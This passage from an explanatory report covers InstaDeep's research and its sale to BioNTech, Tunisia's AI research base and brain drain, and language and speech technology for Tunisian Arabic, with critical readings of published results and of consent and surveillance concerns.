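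On two- and three-dimensional packing problems, the program did better than tree search alone, hand-written packing rules and a conventional optimisation solver, though these problems were small compared with a ship's cargo. The paper also examines a weakness of the method, which ranks all scores in a single list even though some problems are harder than others. A score of 0.84 may be poor for boxes that fit together easily and excellent for awkward ones.

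InstaDeep later released some of its research tools for anyone to use. Jumanji (2023) is a collection of simulated problems, including packing, routing and scheduling, on which researchers can train and compare programs. The simulations run on the same graphics processors as the learning program, which removes a common bottleneck and lets thousands of copies run at once. Mava (2021) is for problems with several learners, such as trains sharing a track. These are harder because each learner's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. Both tools save university groups with little money a lot of programming.

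InstaDeep's commercial record is clearest in circuit boards. It sells DeepPCB, a service that works out how to lay the copper connections between a board's components without letting them cross. Thomas reports that DeepPCB designs complex boards in less than 24 hours, but an engineer would also want to know how much of the layout needs correcting afterwards. Another product, DeepPack, applies the packing work to shipping containers.

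Rail scheduling is less advanced. When Deutsche Bahn invested in 2022, InstaDeep described automated scheduling as a "moonshot product" the two companies were working on. In April 2024, Khiri still listed the full automation of routing on Germany's national railways among the company's current projects, along with work on operations at Frankfurt airport. Neither account is evidence that InstaDeep's software runs German trains.

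### Language models for DNA

A language model learns to predict missing or following pieces of a sequence. The best-known ones work on text, but the method needs only a long sequence with regular patterns, such as DNA. DNA's four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, make up genes and the stretches that switch genes on and off. Laboratories can read these letters cheaply, but experiments to find out what a given stretch does are slow, so a model that learns from unlabelled DNA is attractive.

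InstaDeep's best-known model of this kind is the Nucleotide Transformer, which Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez, Mendoza-Revilla and colleagues described in a 2023 preprint with partners at Nvidia and the Technical University of Munich. It cuts DNA into tokens, or units, of six letters, so ATGGCATTCAGGCCATAA becomes ATGGCA, TTCAGG and CCATAA. During training, the program hides about 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts each one from those around it. If TTCAGG is hidden, the model assigns a probability to each of the 4,096 (four to the sixth power) possible six-letter tokens. Training then adjusts the model to give TTCAGG a higher probability next time. To predict well, the model has to learn regularities that often reflect what the DNA does.

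The first models had 500 million or 2.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Some were trained on the human reference genome, others on 3,202 human genomes from many populations, and others on the genomes of 850 species. Both model size and the variety of the training data affected performance. The large model trained on many species generally did better than the one of the same size trained only on human genomes, probably because any two people's DNA is nearly identical, so more human genomes add little new information.

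The researchers tested the models on 18 tasks, such as recognising the start of a gene or the points where a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages. They first left the model unchanged and fed its internal representation of the DNA to a simple classifier. This matched or beat specialised methods on 11 tasks. When they also adjusted the model to each task, it matched or beat them on 15.

Outside comparisons have been less favourable. In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (2024), Tang, Koo and colleagues compared several such models, including InstaDeep's, with conventional networks given only the raw DNA letters. The language models' representations gave no substantial advantage in predicting how DNA regulates genes. InstaDeep's original design also read only about 6,000 letters at a time, although a regulatory switch can control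 a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away. Its six-letter tokens are another problem, because inserting one letter shifts the boundaries of every token after it.

The third version, released in December 2025, changed both features. It reads single letters and takes in up to a million at once. InstaDeep trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA and then on about 16,000 sets of laboratory measurements and annotations from 24 animal and plant species. Because it learns from experiments as well as from hidden letters, its results are hard to credit to language modelling alone. Its developers report higher accuracy than leading rivals in predicting gene activity and annotating genomes. They also used it to design enhancers, short stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, and tested the designs in the laboratory. The largest model has about 650 million parameters, a quarter as many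 as the largest model in 2023.

### Variants and protein fragments

During the pandemic InstaDeep and BioNTech applied similar models to the coronavirus. Laboratories were uploading thousands of new sequences a week, far more than anyone could test. The companies' early-warning system gave each variant two scores based on the sequence of its spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells.

The immune escape score combined a language model's measure of how much the new spike differed from earlier ones with the number of mutations at sites where known antibodies attach. The fitness score estimated how well the variant could spread, based on a simulation of how tightly the spike binds to human cells and the language model's estimate of how plausible the sequence was. Variants that ranked high on both went on a watch list. The researchers checked both scores against laboratory tests.

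InstaDeep said in January 2022 that the system had identified more than 90% of the variants designated by the World Health Organization (WHO), on average two months early. The journal version, *Early computational detection of potential high-risk SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023), covers more variants and reports a shorter lead, with all 16 identified on average more than a month and a half early, using a watch list of less than 0.3% of each week's new variants. Both results are good, but the researchers obtained many of the early flags by running the system on past data, when nobody could act on them. The lead is also measured against the date of WHO's designation, which usually came some time after scientists had begun to worry. The system flagged Omicron on the day its sequence became available, but WHO designated that variant within days.

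InstaNovo, which InstaDeep developed with the Technical University of Denmark, is a model that identifies fragments of proteins. Laboratories identify proteins by cutting them into short chains, breaking these up further and weighing the pieces. The usual software then looks for a match in a database of known proteins, which fails if the protein isn't there. InstaNovo instead works out the order of the amino acids directly from the weights, and a companion model, InstaNovo+, refines that answer over several rounds. Eloff, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods and the discovery of previously unreported fragments in *InstaNovo enables diffusion-powered de novo peptide sequencing in large-scale proteomics experiments* (2025). The results can still be hard to confirm, because a new fragment has no database entry to check it against, and two amino acids, leucine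 and isoleucine, weigh exactly the same.

### The sale

BioNTech had worked with InstaDeep since 2019, opened a joint laboratory with it in 2020 and bought a stake in the 2022 funding round. On 10 January 2023, BioNTech (2023) announced that it would buy the rest of the company for about £362 million in cash and BioNTech shares, plus up to about £200 million if InstaDeep met performance targets. About 240 employees were expected to join the group, and the number had grown to about 290 when the sale closed on 31 July.

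The maximum was therefore £562 million, or 684 million US dollars at the time. Disrupt Africa reported this correctly, but a TechCabal headline gave £582 million. Other published totals differ because they measure different things. The €408 million that some Tunisian media quote is roughly the initial payment in euros. At closing, BioNTech (2023) put the whole price, including the performance payments, at about €500 million, which was less than the January maximum. BioNTech's share price had fallen since January, and accountants normally record performance payments at their expected value, which probably explains most of the difference. None of these figures includes the shares that BioNTech already owned.

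Khaled Ben Jilani of AfricInvest, one of InstaDeep's backers, told TechCrunch that the investors had not expected the sale so soon, and most of the 100 million dollars raised the previous year was still unspent.

### InstaDeep in late 2026

BioNTech promised that InstaDeep would be the centrepiece of its AI work and would continue to serve clients in other industries. Sifted reported in January 2025 that InstaDeep was still operationally independent, with Beguir as chief executive. Register data in Endole's profile show that the British company's turnover rose by 77% in 2024 to £61 million and its staff grew from 72 to 104. The profile does not separate sales to outside clients from work for BioNTech, so much of the growth may have come from the parent company. At the start of 2026 the company had a single shareholder, and its directors included BioNTech's finance and operating chiefs alongside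 Beguir and Slim.

BioNTech, InstaDeep's parent company, is changing its chief executive. Ugur Sahin, the co-founder who bought InstaDeep and wanted to turn BioNTech into a technology company, is leaving to run a new start-up. Guido Oelkers, the head of the Swedish drug maker Sobi, will succeed him by 1 February 2027 and continue BioNTech's shift towards cancer drugs, according to Alvarado (2026), in *BioNTech taps Sobi executive Oelkers as its next CEO*. InstaDeep's work on choosing targets for personalised cancer vaccines fits that plan well, but its work on circuit boards and trains does not. Oelkers could reasonably question why a cancer company owns that work, though it is not known whether he will.

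InstaDeep still has an office in Tunis, but it is no longer the company's largest. Paris had 150 employees in January 2025, and Khiri had put the company's total at 350 the previous spring. BioNTech's sale announcements do not break the staff down by country, and the figure of just over 30 in Tunisia dates from 2019, so the current size of the Tunis office is uncertain. Its researchers have also worked on TunBERT, a language model for Tunisian Arabic.

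Beguir was still chief executive in January 2026, when he visited the governor of Tataouine to discuss AI projects there. Tunisie Numérique's *InstaDeep Plans Major Investments in Tataouine* (2026) relays the governorate's account that he intends to invest "several billion millimes". At a thousand millimes to the dinar, that is several million dinars, or perhaps one or two million US dollars, which would be welcome in a poor region but is modest compared with the sale price. In November 2026 the Tunisian press introduced him only as InstaDeep's founder, which leaves open whether he still ran the company.

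### What Tunisia gained and lost

InstaDeep's headquarters had left Tunisia years before the 2023 sale, which people often describe as the moment the country lost the company. The sale transferred ownership, and with it any future profits and the final say over where the company hires. Investors from Germany, the United States and the Gulf already held part of the shares before the sale.

Some of the money did reach Tunisians. Co-founder Slim was living in Tunisia, according to the register data, and AfricInvest, which has Tunisian roots, made an estimated ten times its investment or more. InstaDeep also adjusted salaries to the local cost of living but granted stock options on the same terms in every country. Beguir told Thomas that this had created "a good number of millionaires" in Tunisia, Lagos and Cape Town, but he did not say how many or in which currency.

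Training is the other direct benefit. In July 2024 InstaDeep and GoMyCode, a coding school, announced Project Tatooine, a programme for towns that technology companies usually overlook, including Kasserine, Sidi Bouzid and Tataouine. Launch Base Africa's *With Project Tatooine, Tunisia Stakes Claim as Africa's Next Tech Powerhouse* (2024) reports a target of 4,000 internships. If most of them took place, the programme reached many more Tunisians than InstaDeep has ever employed.

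InstaDeep's value as an example to other founders is harder to judge. Baouendi writes in *Is Tunisia Poised to Become a Leading Deep Tech Hub* that the news took the country's start-up scene "by storm", and the prime minister, Najla Bouden, honoured both founders at a ceremony in Tunis. But founders who study InstaDeep may conclude that they should register in London and sell to foreigners. That is a poor lesson for the Tunisian treasury, even if it is sound advice for a founder. Tunisia probably still gained on balance, because a company that had stayed at home with a few thousand dollars of sales would have paid little tax.

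### Beguir on Tunisia's chances

Beguir has long been optimistic about African AI. In 2024 he predicted "10 InstaDeeps in 10 years" if governments removed obstacles such as the difficulty researchers have moving between African countries. He wants Tunisia to give more work visas to foreign experts with at least ten years' experience, because many Tunisians are eager to learn and too few people there can teach them.

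Beguir is less consistent about the cost of competing. In 2023 he told TechCrunch that AI had a much lower barrier to entry than past technologies. Two years later he told Sifted that success was almost entirely a question of scale, and that the winners would have a million or even ten million graphics processors. The two statements are compatible only if they concern different businesses. Training the largest models is out of reach for Tunisia, but Tunisian companies can build applications on other people's models. Beguir's advice to African founders, to solve local problems that the tech giants will neglect, applies to building applications.

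Beguir's most recent comments came in a radio interview in late November 2026. Bahoury (2026), in *L’IA est une chance historique pour la Tunisie, affirme Karim Beguir*, reports him saying that AI is a historic opportunity for the country. He said most companies are not ready for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In his view, companies give AI to individual employees as an assistant, but building it into the way teams work is harder and more useful. Réalités' *Karim Beguir analyse l’accélération de l’intelligence artificielle et les enjeux de souveraineté* (2026) also reports him saying that agents already produce half of all internet traffic. That figure is probably too high, because it is close to common estimates for all automated traffic, most of which comes from much simpler programs.

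He also argued that it is easier to create a company around AI from the start than to convert an existing one. This favours a country with many young engineers and few large firms to convert, which may be why he is hopeful. It is less encouraging for existing Tunisian companies, because the ITCEQ study found few of them ready for large-scale AI.

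## Researchers, the 2022 Indaba and computing for Tunisian Arabic

The young engineers who give Beguir hope come mostly from a few public engineering schools, which also do much of Tunisia's AI research. Tunis has the national engineering school (ENIT), Sup'Com for telecommunications, ENSI for computer science and INSAT for applied science. Sfax, the second-largest city, has an engineering school and the Digital Research Centre of Sfax, a public institute in its technology park.

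Some Tunisian AI research happens outside computing departments. At the Institut Pasteur de Tunis, a public medical research institute, Amna Harigua uses AI to look for drugs against leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. On 4 November 2026 she won the Pasteur Network's prize for scientific talent, which was reserved that year for work on AI, according to allAfrica. The prize money supports a search for promising compounds, so a treatment is still a long way off.

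### What a publication rank shows

The government's main evidence that this research is strong is Tunisia's rank of 29th in the world for AI publications. It cites the rank without giving the number of papers, and the rank's significance depends on how the index counts publications.

*Leveraging Data Collection and Unsupervised Learning for Code-Switched Tunisian Arabic* (Ben Abdallah, Kabboudi and colleagues, 2023) has four authors, one each at Tunis Business School, the University of Michigan-Dearborn, the company Abshore and Télécom Paris. Many indexes credit a whole paper to every country in its list of addresses, so Tunisia gets as much credit for this paper as if all four worked in Tunis. An index that divides credit among authors would give Tunis Business School a quarter. Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 native speakers of Tunisian Arabic for *SLURP-TN*, but they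 list only addresses in Paris and Avignon, so Tunisia gets no credit for that paper under either method.

A high rank therefore shows that many academics with a Tunisian address publish on AI, but it is weak evidence of the resources they have. Both teams above ran their experiments on French national supercomputers. Gharbi, Arfaoui and colleagues, who all worked in Tunisia, relied on Google's Colab service for *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) and had to drop some experiments because its graphics processors were too weak.

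### Engineers who leave

Tunisia's national migration survey, published in 2021, estimated that about 39,000 engineers left the country between 2015 and 2020. That is some 6,500 a year, compared with roughly 8,000 new engineering graduates. The estimate covers all branches of engineering, and there is no separate figure for AI researchers.

Tunisia does benefit from some of its emigrants' work. Research groups in France have produced much of the speech data for Tunisian Arabic, and ATUGE, the graduates' association, wrote the most candid of the strategy papers. Companies founded abroad bring the country less. allAfrica profiles Aziz Belkhiria, a Tunisian co-founder of DPhi Space in Lausanne, which in spring 2026 ran an AI model on board a spacecraft to describe a picture of the Earth. His success is good publicity for Tunisian talent, but he took his degree in Lausanne, the firm raised its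 first 2.1 million Swiss francs there, and its jobs are in Switzerland.

Sami Ayari, who co-founded the Tunisian AI Society and works for the French bank BNP Paribas, wants emigrants to mentor start-ups, do joint research and invest from abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, reports that Ayari thinks this requires a climate of trust, a dedicated technology fund and clearer rules on moving capital. The rules are probably the hardest to achieve, given Tunisia's currency controls. Ayari gives no figure for what emigrants already invest.

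### The Deep Learning Indaba in Tunis

The Deep Learning Indaba, named after a Zulu word for a gathering, is a yearly week of teaching and research for African machine-learning students and researchers. Volunteers started it in Johannesburg in 2017 and held it in Stellenbosch in 2018 and Nairobi in 2019. They had planned to hold the 2020 edition in Tunis, but the pandemic delayed it until August 2022, when several hundred people from across the continent came for the first Indaba in North Africa. The programme included the usual lectures, coding sessions, research posters, workshops and mentoring. Technology companies pay for most of the event, and InstaDeep was among the sponsors in Tunis.

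The Indaba also supports IndabaX, a series of shorter events that volunteers run in their own countries. Tunisia, Algeria, Morocco and Egypt have held them, some before 2022. The group North Africans in ML has organised sessions at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

No lasting effect of the 2022 Indaba on Tunisian research is documented. Most of the early work on Tunisian Arabic came before it, which weakens the case for one. The Tunis start-up iCompass was already presenting data at an African language-technology workshop in 2020. Ben Abdallah's team published a year after the Indaba, but they acknowledge a French defence innovation agency and a French supercomputing centre. The week of lectures may well have changed individual careers, but nobody seems to have checked.

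### Why Derja is hard for computers

Tunisians speak Derja, an Arabic dialect with many words from Tamazight (the Berber language), French, Italian and Turkish. They learn to write Standard Arabic at school, but Derja has no official spelling. Online they write it either in Arabic script or in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and digits. Mahdi (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, gives a short example:

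| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Arabizi | fesh takra? |
| Arabic script | فاش تقرأ؟ |
| English | What are you studying? |

The second letter of the second Arabic word, ق, is a deep "k" with no Latin equivalent. This writer used *k*, but others use *q* or the digit 9, which looks a little like it. The first word can end in *sh* or, as in French, *ch*, and its vowel can be *e* or *a*. With four spellings of the first word and three of the second, the question can be typed in twelve ways. A program trained on only one of them may treat the others as unknown words. Even in Arabic script, the verb is ambiguous because it usually means "read" in Standard Arabic but also "study" in Derja. A model that uses the Standard Arabic meaning could easily translate the question as "What are you reading?"

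Other digits stand for other sounds. *TUNIZI* (Fourati, Messaoudi and Haddad, 2020) lists *3asslema* (hello), *chna7welek* (how are you) and *5dhit* (I took). It also cites a comparison of five Arabic dialects in which Tunisian shared the fewest words with the other four, so data from Egypt or Syria is of limited help.

Speakers also switch languages mid-sentence. In the SLURP-TN recordings, about 54% of the training sentences mix Derja with French or English. A speech recogniser has to identify the language of each word before it can spell it.

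### The first datasets and TunBERT

Researchers first needed labelled examples, and *T-Hsab* (Haddad, Mulki and Oueslati, 2019) provided the first public collection of Tunisian comments marked as hateful, abusive or normal. Of its 6,039 comments, 3,834 are normal. A simple statistical classifier that only had to separate normal comments from the rest scored 92.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

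TUNIZI followed in 2020 with 9,210 YouTube comments written in Arabizi, a script that earlier annotated Tunisian datasets had left out. Five native speakers divided the comments among themselves and marked 4,372 as positive and 4,838 as negative. The collection has 79,862 words, of which 22,850 are distinct. Each distinct word appears three or four times on average, probably in part because writers spell freely.

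iCompass and InstaDeep then built TunBERT, a language model that learned Derja by guessing hidden words, much as InstaDeep's later DNA models guess hidden letters. Messaoudi, Haddad and colleagues (2021), in *TunBERT*, trained it on 500,000 sentences from social media, blogs and websites, using four graphics processors for about five days. They put the text at 67.2 megabytes, roughly 1/350 of what AraBERT, a model for Standard Arabic, had learned from. They also give a total of 48 million words, which can't be right for a file of that size, since it leaves less than the space of one Arabic letter for each word.

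TunBERT did best at judging whether Facebook comments about television shows were positive or negative, with 97.0% correct against 95.6% for AraBERT. On tweets about the 2014 elections it scored 81.2%, well behind an older, simpler method at 88.2%. It was also poor at answering questions about a dialect version of the Tunisian constitution, finding the exact answer 2% of the time. Extra training on Standard Arabic raised this to 28%, slightly below two of its three rivals. The paper's conclusion that TunBERT set a new record on every dataset contradicts its own tables.

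TunBERT's score for telling Tunisian from other Arabic dialects (F1 of 87, against 77 for AraBERT) also calls for caution. The researchers had only 747 Tunisian tweets for training, so they added Facebook comments, while the other dialects came from Twitter. The model may partly have learned to tell Facebook from Twitter. Even so, TunBERT showed that training on a small amount of untidy dialect text can match training on far more newspaper Arabic on some tasks. It handles only Arabic script, so it can't use TUNIZI.

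One researcher, Hatem Haddad, is an author of all four of these early works, including TEET. Computing for Derja began with very few people.

### Speech that mixes languages

Speech researchers measure mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words. Ben Abdallah's team print an eleven-word sentence that begins in Derja and ends in English, roughly "although they don't know me, I mean, they were, they were helping me out". Their program wrote "the war" for the first "they were", left out the word for "I mean" and used a shorter form of "although". Those four errors give a rate of 36%, though a reader might not object to the shorter "although".

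Their dataset, TunSwitch, has two labelled parts. For the first, 89 volunteers read out 2,631 Derja phrases, which took about three hours. The second has about nine hours of radio shows and podcasts, in which 13.9% of the words are French and 13.3% English. The team trained separate recognisers for Derja, French and English, then a small "mixer" network that combined their outputs letter by letter. A model of likely word sequences corrected the result.

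The finished system had a word error rate of 29.47% on the mixed speech, compared with 85.9% for the best general-purpose model tested. The text used to train the final correction step made a large difference. Without correction the rate was 40.65%, and a correction model trained on pure Derja raised it to 47.45%. The test recordings last only 25 minutes, so small differences mean little.

The team also asked 25 Tunisians to judge whether whole transcripts were acceptable. Automatic scoring found an error in 96% of the mixed sentences, but the human judges rejected only 66.5%. For the sentences in pure Derja, the figures were 76% and 34.5%. The team attribute part of the gap to spelling, because scoring software counts a word as wrong if the reference transcript spells it differently. However, the judges agreed with each other only 80% of the time and may have missed small mistakes.

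More data came in 2025. The LinTO collection, released in April, contains transcribed audio from varied speakers and a separate body of text, and includes Tunisian Arabic mixed with French and English. *TEDxTN*, by Bougares, Mdhaffar and colleagues, presents transcripts and English translations of 108 TEDx talks. The talks total about 25 hours, and the speakers come from more than eleven regions.

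### Large language models on Derja

Mahdi, an engineering student at ENIT, tested seven general-purpose language models in November 2025. He collected 100 Arabizi comments from social media, rewrote each one in Arabic script, translated it into English and labelled its sentiment.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was best at converting Arabizi to Arabic script, with about 15 character errors per hundred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 19 and DeepSeek-R1 made 21. Qwen 3 made 316, which is possible only if it wrote far more text than needed. Gemini also led in translation, scoring 0.45 on METEOR, a measure from 0 to 1 that allows for synonyms. The three weakest models scored about 0.1.

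Sentiment was harder for all of them. GPT-4o Mini labelled 60% of the comments correctly, Claude 58% and Gemini 46%. Mixtral got 41%, barely above the 37% that a program would get by answering "positive" every time.

Mahdi calls the test a pilot. It used only 100 comments, so a score of 60% could easily be ten points too high or too low, and GPT-4o Mini led Claude by just two comments. One person made all the reference answers. Newer models have since replaced those he tested, some of which, like GPT-4o Mini, were already small or old. The scores are best read as a starting point for a larger test on current models.

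### Speech results from 2026

In January, *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 freely available speech recognition models, without extra training, on Standard Arabic and 14 dialects. The lowest word error rate for Tunisian was 74.31%, from Meta's largest Omnilingual system, which had a rate of 10.19% for Standard Arabic. Some models had rates above 200% for Tunisian, partly because they failed to stop producing text.

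Training on Tunisian speech closes much of that gap. SLURP-TN, from March 2026, contains about five hours of speech, made up of 4,165 short requests on topics such as alarms, email and the weather. Without further training, OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 79.7% on these requests. A different model already trained on TEDxTN had a rate of 59.5%, which fell to 33.6% after it was also trained on SLURP-TN recordings.

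The best results come from NADI, a yearly contest on Arabic dialects, whose 2026 edition included nearly two hours of new Tunisian talks and podcasts that mix in French and English. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports that ignoring one common spelling difference lowered the top five teams' error rate by 0.29 points, or about 2% of their errors. This implies an error rate of around 15%, about half of TunSwitch's in 2023. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but the progress is probably real.

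Understanding a request is still harder than transcribing it. In the same contest, the best system identified what a Tunisian speaker wanted in 76% of cases. The winning team had an error rate of 94% in picking out details, such as the hour for an alarm.

None of the 21 teams gave a Tunisian affiliation. The team that best identified what speakers wanted came from Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco. Foreign interest is good for people who want to talk to their phones in Tunisian Arabic, but it also means that Tunisian institutions have little part in the most advanced work on their own dialect.

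### Uses, misuse and consent

Fourati and colleagues had commercial uses in mind for TUNIZI, such as measuring customer satisfaction and planning sales. SLURP-TN is meant for voice assistants. The hate-speech collections are for automatically finding abusive comments, which could help a platform with few moderators who read Derja.

TEET, the larger of those collections, shows how such a tool could go wrong. Gharbi and colleagues searched social media for words that often appear in abuse, gathered 10,091 comments, and labelled 6,118 of them abusive, 3,155 hateful and only 818 normal. The name of one political party, Aïch Tounsi, appears 169 times. A program trained on data where a party's name appears mostly in abusive comments may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Adding T-HSAB's normal comments reduces this risk, and the best classifier on the combined data had an F1 of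 85 across the three labels.

The labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of hate is a comment calling Tunisia a country of immorality, which insults a country but threatens nobody. Two annotators each labelled half of the comments, so nobody can check how often they would have agreed. A wrong label does little harm if a platform only hides the comment, but it could do much more if police used the tool to look for suspects under Decree-Law 54, a possibility the TEET paper does not discuss.

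The speech researchers are more explicit. Elleuch and colleagues say that nobody should use SLURP-TN for surveillance or discrimination, and the organisers of NADI name surveillance and fraud as risks of their work. These warnings don't bind anyone who builds their own system from the published methods. Decree-Law 54 already allows the interception of calls, and better recognition of Derja would make recordings much easier to search. Transcripts with 75% of the words wrong are almost useless for searching, but those with 15% wrong can still be useful. There is no public evidence that the Tunisian authorities use such tools.

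Consent practices differ in the same way. The 55 speakers in SLURP-TN gave informed consent, and the researchers removed personal identifiers. The papers on TUNIZI, TunBERT and TEET describe collecting social media comments but do not mention the commenters' consent. Mahdi removed usernames and links but does not mention consent either. Tunisia's 2004 data law normally requires consent for the use of personal data. A researcher could argue that a public comment is no longer personal once the name is removed, but this argument is weakened by the fact that anyone who finds the original online can often see who wrote it.
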